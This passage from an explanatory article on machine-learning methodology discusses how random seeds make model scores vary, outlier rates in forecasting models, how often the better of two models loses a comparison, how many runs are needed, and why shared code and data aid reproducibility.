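Autoformer again accounts for much of the correlation. It had the highest average error in all 24 combinations and nearly always the widest range. Without it, the correlation across the remaining 70 distributions falls to 0.28, which is weak on the study's scale, so a good average score does not reliably mean that a model's results will vary little.

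### Outliers and tail risk

Coakley and Gundersen draw their strongest conclusion from the outliers. Forecasting models averaged 2.83 underperforming outliers per 100 runs, and image models averaged 1.0, excluding pretrained ones. They call this a higher tail risk, the risk of rare, very bad results, and warn of catastrophic failures in fields such as medicine and finance.

Their detailed results show large differences between the four forecasting models:

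| Models | Underperforming outliers | Distributions | Outliers per 100 runs | Median range (MAE) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All image models, random weights | 22 | 22 | 1.0 | – |
| iTransformer | 25 | 22 | 1.1 | 0.006 |
| TSMixer | 34 | 24 | 1.4 | 0.008 |
| Autoformer | 72 | 24 | 3.0 | 0.069 |
| NLinear | 135 | 24 | 5.6 | 0.004 |

NLinear produced 135 of the 266 outliers, while iTransformer and TSMixer had only slightly more outliers per 100 runs than the image models. The high outlier rate seems to be more a property of two models than of forecasting in general.

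NLinear also had the narrowest typical range. The outlier rule compares each run with the other runs of the same model, so a steady model can have many outliers that hardly differ from its other scores. On ETTm1 at horizon 720, NLinear had 14 high-error outliers, but all 100 runs lay within 0.0023 of each other. Its average error was 0.4510, so its worst run was below 0.454. Autoformer had only one high-error outlier there, but its average error was 0.5028, so NLinear was the better choice for avoiding bad forecasts.

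Some outliers are large enough to matter. On ETTh2 at horizon 336, NLinear had an average error of 0.4277, a range of 0.0608 and a very high skewness of 8.36. These figures imply that its worst run had an error of about 0.48 or 0.49, which is worse than Autoformer's average of 0.4756. On ETTh2 at horizon 192, Autoformer had 13 high-error outliers, and its range was a quarter of its average error.

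Coakley and Gundersen chose the outlier count because it works for both accuracy and forecast error. They had considered the average of the worst few percent of runs, but it depends on the scale of the scores, which is a good reason not to use it to compare image models with forecasting models. But the four forecasting models share a scale on each dataset, so the average of the worst five runs would be a better measure of risk for comparing them.

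Developers can also test a model on new data before they use it. If an unlucky seed produced a bad model during training, the test will often reveal it. The danger is greater if a company retrains its models automatically or has little data for testing.

Coakley and Gundersen suggest that image models have fewer bad outliers than time-series models because researchers have worked more on regularisation for images. Regularisation methods keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. They found 12,704 papers that mention such methods for images and 710 for time series, but they did not test whether adding or removing a method changes the number of outliers. Autoformer and iTransformer use the same two methods from Coakley and Gundersen's list, dropout and early stopping, yet Autoformer had more than twice as many bad outliers per 100 runs and a typical range about 11 times as wide.

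### One environment and modest models

All the runs used one type of GPU and one set of software, so the study can't show whether the distributions would differ on other hardware or software. The largest model has 86 million weights, far fewer than current large language models. The vision transformers that started from random weights had too little data to do well. They reached about 78% on CIFAR-10, while the ResNets exceeded 91%.

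A hundred runs are also too few to measure rare failures precisely. If a model fails badly in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that 100 runs will include no such failure.

Coakley and Gundersen kept the hyperparameters and the division into training and test data fixed. They used published hyperparameters for some models, and for others they searched for good ones and then kept them for all 100 runs. According to *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022), changing only the seed gives a small and biased sample of the models that an architecture can produce, because other hyperparameters would produce different ones. Coakley and Gundersen name variation across hyperparameters as an important subject for future work.

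## What the variation means for claims that one model beats another

To decide which of several models performs a task best, researchers often train each one once, or a few times, and pick the one with the best score. This is reliable only if the models' scores differ by more than each model's score varies from run to run.

In *On Reporting Robust and Trustworthy Conclusions from Model Comparison Studies*, Gundersen, Shamsaliei and colleagues (2023) repeated experiments many times with leading models for time series forecasting and image classification, changing only the seed. They found that such experiments easily lead to wrong conclusions, and they propose several measures for comparing models that differ only slightly. On a dataset of exchange rates, according to Coakley and Gundersen, a single model's performance varied more from seed to seed than the two forecasting networks, N-BEATS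 and DeepAR, differed from each other, so the choice of seed could matter more than the choice of model.

Others had warned of this. In 2017, Reimers and Gurevych reran two systems that find names in text, with published F1-scores of 90.94% and 91.21%. Over many seeds, the system with the lower published score did better. In 2019, Bouthillier and colleagues found that a ranking of image classifiers based on one seed often changes with another seed, especially on simple datasets.

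### How often the better model loses

The averages and standard deviations in the 2026 study are enough to estimate this risk. Suppose that model A is better on average than model B, and that a researcher trains each of them n times and compares the two averages. If the runs are independent and the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the chance that A comes out behind is

P(A loses) = Φ( −(mean A − mean B) × √n / √(SD A² + SD B²) )

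Here SD is the standard deviation between seeds, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

On the aerial pictures of UC Merced, ViT-B-16 averaged 88.37% (SD 1.03) and ViT-S-16 averaged 88.18% (SD 0.93). The gap is 0.19 points, and the combined standard deviation is √(1.03² + 0.93²) = 1.39. Assuming normally distributed scores, the chance of picking the wrong winner from one run of each model is Φ(−0.19/1.39) = Φ(−0.137), or about 45%. (Scores on 420 pictures move in steps of 0.24 points, so about 7% of comparisons would be ties, and the 45% includes half of them.) Since Φ(−1.645) = 0.05, reducing the risk to 5% requires averaging (1.645 × 1.39 / 0.19)², or about 144, runs of each model.

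| Models on UC Merced | Gap (points) | Wrong winner, one run each | Runs each for a 5% risk | Runs each to confirm the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B-16 and ViT-S-16 | 0.19 | 45% | 144 | about 420 |
| ResNet18 and ResNet50 | 0.75 | 28% | 9 | about 25 |
| ResNet18 and ResNet101 | 1.23 | 19% | 4 | about 10 |

The numbers in the last column are larger because a researcher usually wants to rule out chance as well as rank the models correctly. They come from the standard formula n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (SD A² + SD B²) / gap², which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap with a test that has a 5% false-positive rate.

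The calculation for the two vision transformers also treats their measured averages as exact. With 100 runs each, the gap of 0.19 points has a standard error of 0.14, and a gap at least that wide would occur about 17% of the time if the models were equally good. The 2026 study therefore doesn't establish which of the two is better on this dataset, even with far more runs than usual.

Researchers rarely know the standard deviations in advance. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot of about ten seeds to estimate how much the difference between the models varies. The researcher then decides what improvement would be worth having and calculates the number of runs needed to detect it. With only ten seeds, however, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about a quarter, so the number of runs can easily be off by half.

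Reporting only the best run makes comparisons between models even less reliable. Someone who trains ViT-S-16 ten times and publishes the top score would report about 89.6% on average, more than a point above the average of ViT-B-16.

Trying several seeds and keeping the best model is a legitimate way to build a product, and *We need to talk about random seeds* lists it among the safe uses of seeds. The risky uses are comparing models with one fixed seed and comparing distributions of results in which only the seed varies. More than half of the 85 language-processing articles in its sample contained a risky use. The calculation above is also risky by this standard, because each model had one set of hyperparameters and better settings might change how the models rank.

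### Choosing a statistical test

Coakley and Gundersen advise researchers to report the whole distribution of scores and to compare models with tests that don't assume the scores follow a bell curve. One common test of this kind ranks the runs of both models in a single list and checks whether one model's runs tend to rank higher. This shows which model usually scores higher, but that model may not have the better average or worst case.

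In forecasts for ETTh2 at horizon 336, for example, NLinear had the lowest average error of the four models, but its worst run had an error of about 0.48 or 0.49. iTransformer's average was only 0.005 higher, and none of its runs can have had an error above 0.440, so it may be the better choice for a system that retrains itself without supervision.

Turan and colleagues, whose work Coakley and Gundersen summarise, found that the statistic used to rank classifiers often affects which ones rank highest. They trained older kinds of classifier 1,000 times for each training set size on ten datasets. When they ranked the classifiers by the mean plus or minus two standard deviations instead of the 97.5th percentile, there was a 94% probability that the top three would differ.

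Researchers who want to claim that two models are equally good need an equivalence test, the subject of *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026), because a test that finds no significant difference may have had too few runs to detect one. They choose a margin beforehand and check whether the data show that the gap is smaller than the margin. For the two vision transformers on UC Merced, the usual 90% interval for the gap runs from −0.04 to 0.42 points. So although 100 runs can't show which model is better, they support the claim that the averages differ by less than half a point on these test pictures.

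### Repeating the comparison in several environments

Coakley and colleagues concluded from their 780 runs that nobody can fully trust a claim that one model beats another until researchers have tested it in several hardware and software environments. They point to analytical chemistry, where international bodies recommend repeating an experiment in at least eight laboratories, and suggest a similar strategy for deep learning. They leave the details to future work, including how many environments to use and how different these should be.

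There is no particular reason to use exactly eight computers. If a new environment mostly acts as another random draw, as Zhuang and colleagues' results suggest, changing the seed has the same effect and is easier. But new seeds on the same machine won't reveal a faulty library. If Coakley's team had used a new seed for each run, the cuDNN bug would have looked like ordinary variation.

A sensible compromise is to spread the planned runs over two or three environments and train both models in each, with one repeated seed as a check. This adds little computing time, but setting up the environments takes work.

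*deep-significance* (2022), which presents software for significance tests on neural networks, cites a 2021 finding that varying as many sources of randomness as possible between runs gives a more precise estimate of a model's true performance. If all runs use the same data split and hyperparameters, any advantage or disadvantage that happens to come from those choices affects every run, and averaging can't remove it.

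### More seeds do not cure a small test set

The calculations for UC Merced treat its 420 test pictures as fixed, but the pictures are a sample, and another 420 would produce different scores. For a model with accuracy p on N pictures, the standard error from this sampling is √(p(1 − p)/N). At 90% accuracy on 420 pictures, it is 1.46 percentage points, more than the standard deviation of about 1 point between seeds.

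Averaging over many seeds removes only part of this error. It evens out the differences between runs, which fail on different borderline pictures, but if the test set happens to contain too many hard pictures, every run scores lower. Variances add, so the total of 1.46², or about 2.1, consists of about 1.0 from the individual run and 1.1 from the choice of pictures. An error of about √1.1, or roughly 1 point, therefore remains however many seeds the researcher uses.

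Networks that would do equally well on a very large collection of pictures can still differ by a point or more on 420 of them. The differences among the 100 scores of ViT-B-16 may therefore reflect only how well each network suited these pictures, so they don't show that some seeds produced better networks than others.

Larger test sets reduce the problem. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 0.3 points on CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test pictures, and 1.8 points on RTE, a language benchmark with 277 examples.

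This error affects a comparison between two models less than it affects a single score, because researchers normally test both models on the same pictures. The gap between their scores then depends only on the pictures that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

Suppose two trained networks are tested on the same 420 pictures. The first correctly classifies 12 that the second gets wrong, and the second correctly classifies 8 that the first gets wrong. The gap is four pictures, or 0.95 points. Its standard error is about √20/420, or 1.06 points, roughly half the 2.07 points it would be if each network had a separate test set. Even with the smaller error, the gap is weak evidence that the first network is better, because 20 tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as 12 to 8 about half the time.

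With several runs per model, researchers can average each model's results for each picture and then compare the models picture by picture. This accounts for variation from both training and the choice of test data. It doesn't correct for a test set with too many pictures of a kind that suits one of the models.

### Training a model again and testing it again

Repeated runs can also mean two different things. Researchers can train a new model with another seed, or they can test the same trained model again. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) keeps these apart in an experiment on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The researchers trained two kinds of network, one with a memory and one without, to act in small grid worlds, using the same 30 seeds for both. With S seeds, M maps and R repeated tests of each network on each map, the variance of a network type's average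 score has four parts:

variance = V(seed)/S + V(map)/M + V(seed and map)/(S × M) + V(test)/(S × M × R)

V(seed) measures real differences between training runs, and V(map) is the variation that arises because some maps are harder for every run. V(seed and map) is the variation that arises because some maps suit one run better than another. V(test) is the variation between repeated tests of the same network on the same map.

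More repeated tests reduce only the last part, and more seeds do not reduce V(map), the part due to the maps. V(map) cancels in a comparison on a fixed set of maps because both network types share it, but it matters for claims about new maps.

For image classifiers, V(test) is practically zero. In the study of equivalence testing, researchers retested 1,000 saved networks, which differed only in their training seed, on CIFAR-10. Accuracy matched the published value exactly for 999 of them and differed by one image for the other. Nearly all the variation between those networks' scores on this test set therefore came from training.

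For language models, V(test) can be large, but averaging many attempts at each problem reduces it, as Yuan and colleagues showed on AIME'24. Averaging does not make up for the test having only 30 problems. For a model that solves half of them, the standard error from the choice of problems can be as high as √(0.25/30), or about 9 percentage points. A gain of three points can therefore be repeatable on AIME'24 without showing that the model is better at mathematics in general.

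Repeated tests also can't show whether a new training method is better, because they leave out V(seed). *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026), a paper on models that describe time series in words, reports one run of each training configuration. It gives confidence intervals for the differences between models on one set of questions, and states that these intervals don't cover variation across training runs. Such an interval can support the claim that one trained model beats another, but the difference could still come from the seed rather than the training method.

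The choice of random seed can improve a language model's results. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Dodge and colleagues on BERT, an older language model. Dodge's team searched over seeds when they adapted BERT to new tasks, and improved validation performance by 7% over previously reported results. Readers who didn't know about the seed search might have credited an improvement of that size to a better method.

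Researchers can check a statistical test by using it on models that all come from the same method. *Random effects during training* did this for medical images, training one algorithm, nnU-Net, with 50 seeds on each of three tasks: outlining brain tumours, the hippocampus and parts of the heart. Any "significant" difference between two of the 50 models for a task is a false alarm if a researcher takes it as evidence about the algorithm.

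Runs with similar accuracy can also differ in other ways. Banerjee and colleagues compare the full distribution of a network's outputs with that of a group of networks trained in the same way. Their measure, the trimming level, is roughly the share of test examples they must discount before the distributions match. They use it to suggest how many runs a researcher needs to assess the training process reliably.

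### Models that are too expensive to train twice

Running ten seeds takes ten times as much compute as running one, which can make this advice hard to follow. For the largest models, even a second run may be impractical. *OpenGNS* (2026), a dataset on how noisy the training updates of different models are, mostly contains one seed per setting for this reason. The researchers repeated their image experiments with a second seed and found that the noise measure was almost identical, but their estimates of the largest useful batch size shifted somewhat. Two seeds are too few to estimate the standard deviation well, but they can reveal which results are fragile.

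Careful experimental design can make a small number of runs more informative. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), researchers switched several design features of small language models on and off in 16 combinations and trained each combination with at least two seeds. Each feature was on in half the combinations, so every run helped to estimate the effect of every feature. By pooling the differences between seeds across all combinations, the researchers estimated the noise of a single run at 0.0036 nats (the unit of the model's prediction error). The standard error of a feature's average effect was about 0.0013 nats.

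Pooling works well only if the noise is similar in all combinations and the errors are independent. The researchers point out that the combinations shared training data, so their errors may be correlated.

If a model is too large to train twice, its developers can measure the variation on smaller versions. This gives only a rough guide, because the variation may not rise or fall steadily with size. On both CIFAR datasets, ResNet56 varied more than the smaller ResNet20 and the larger ResNet110. The developers can also limit their claim to the finished models. Showing that one finished model answers questions better than another requires repeated tests on enough questions, but no retraining. Developers need to repeat the training if they credit the result to a new architecture or training method, because the next team that uses the method will get a different result.

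### What shared code and data secure

Publishing code and data lets others check a comparison. In their 2025 paper *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues measured how much this helps. They selected 30 highly cited AI articles from 2012, 2014 and 2016, excluded eight because they could not get the necessary data or hardware, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22.

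| Available material | Articles | Fully reproduced | Partly reproduced | Failed | No result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The team at least partly reproduced 86% of the articles with both code and data, compared with 33% of those with only data. The difference is large, but the sample is small, and Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of 0.06. Many of the failures also provide little evidence about the original claims, because the team ran out of time or got no result.

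"Fully reproduced" is also a fairly generous label, because it means that every experiment the team completed agreed with the article. For one article, the team completed only one experiment out of ten. The team fully reproduced five articles from code and data. For three of them, none of the results were identical to the originals, but the results led to the same conclusions, which makes those results analysis reproducible.

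Four of the articles did not specify their random seeds, and the team still reproduced all four at least in part. A conclusion can hold under a different seed if the effect is large enough. Shared code is a weaker check when the gap between models is small, because rerunning it with the published seed may only repeat a lucky score. Coakley and Gundersen therefore want replication teams to reproduce the distribution of scores over many runs instead of a single number.
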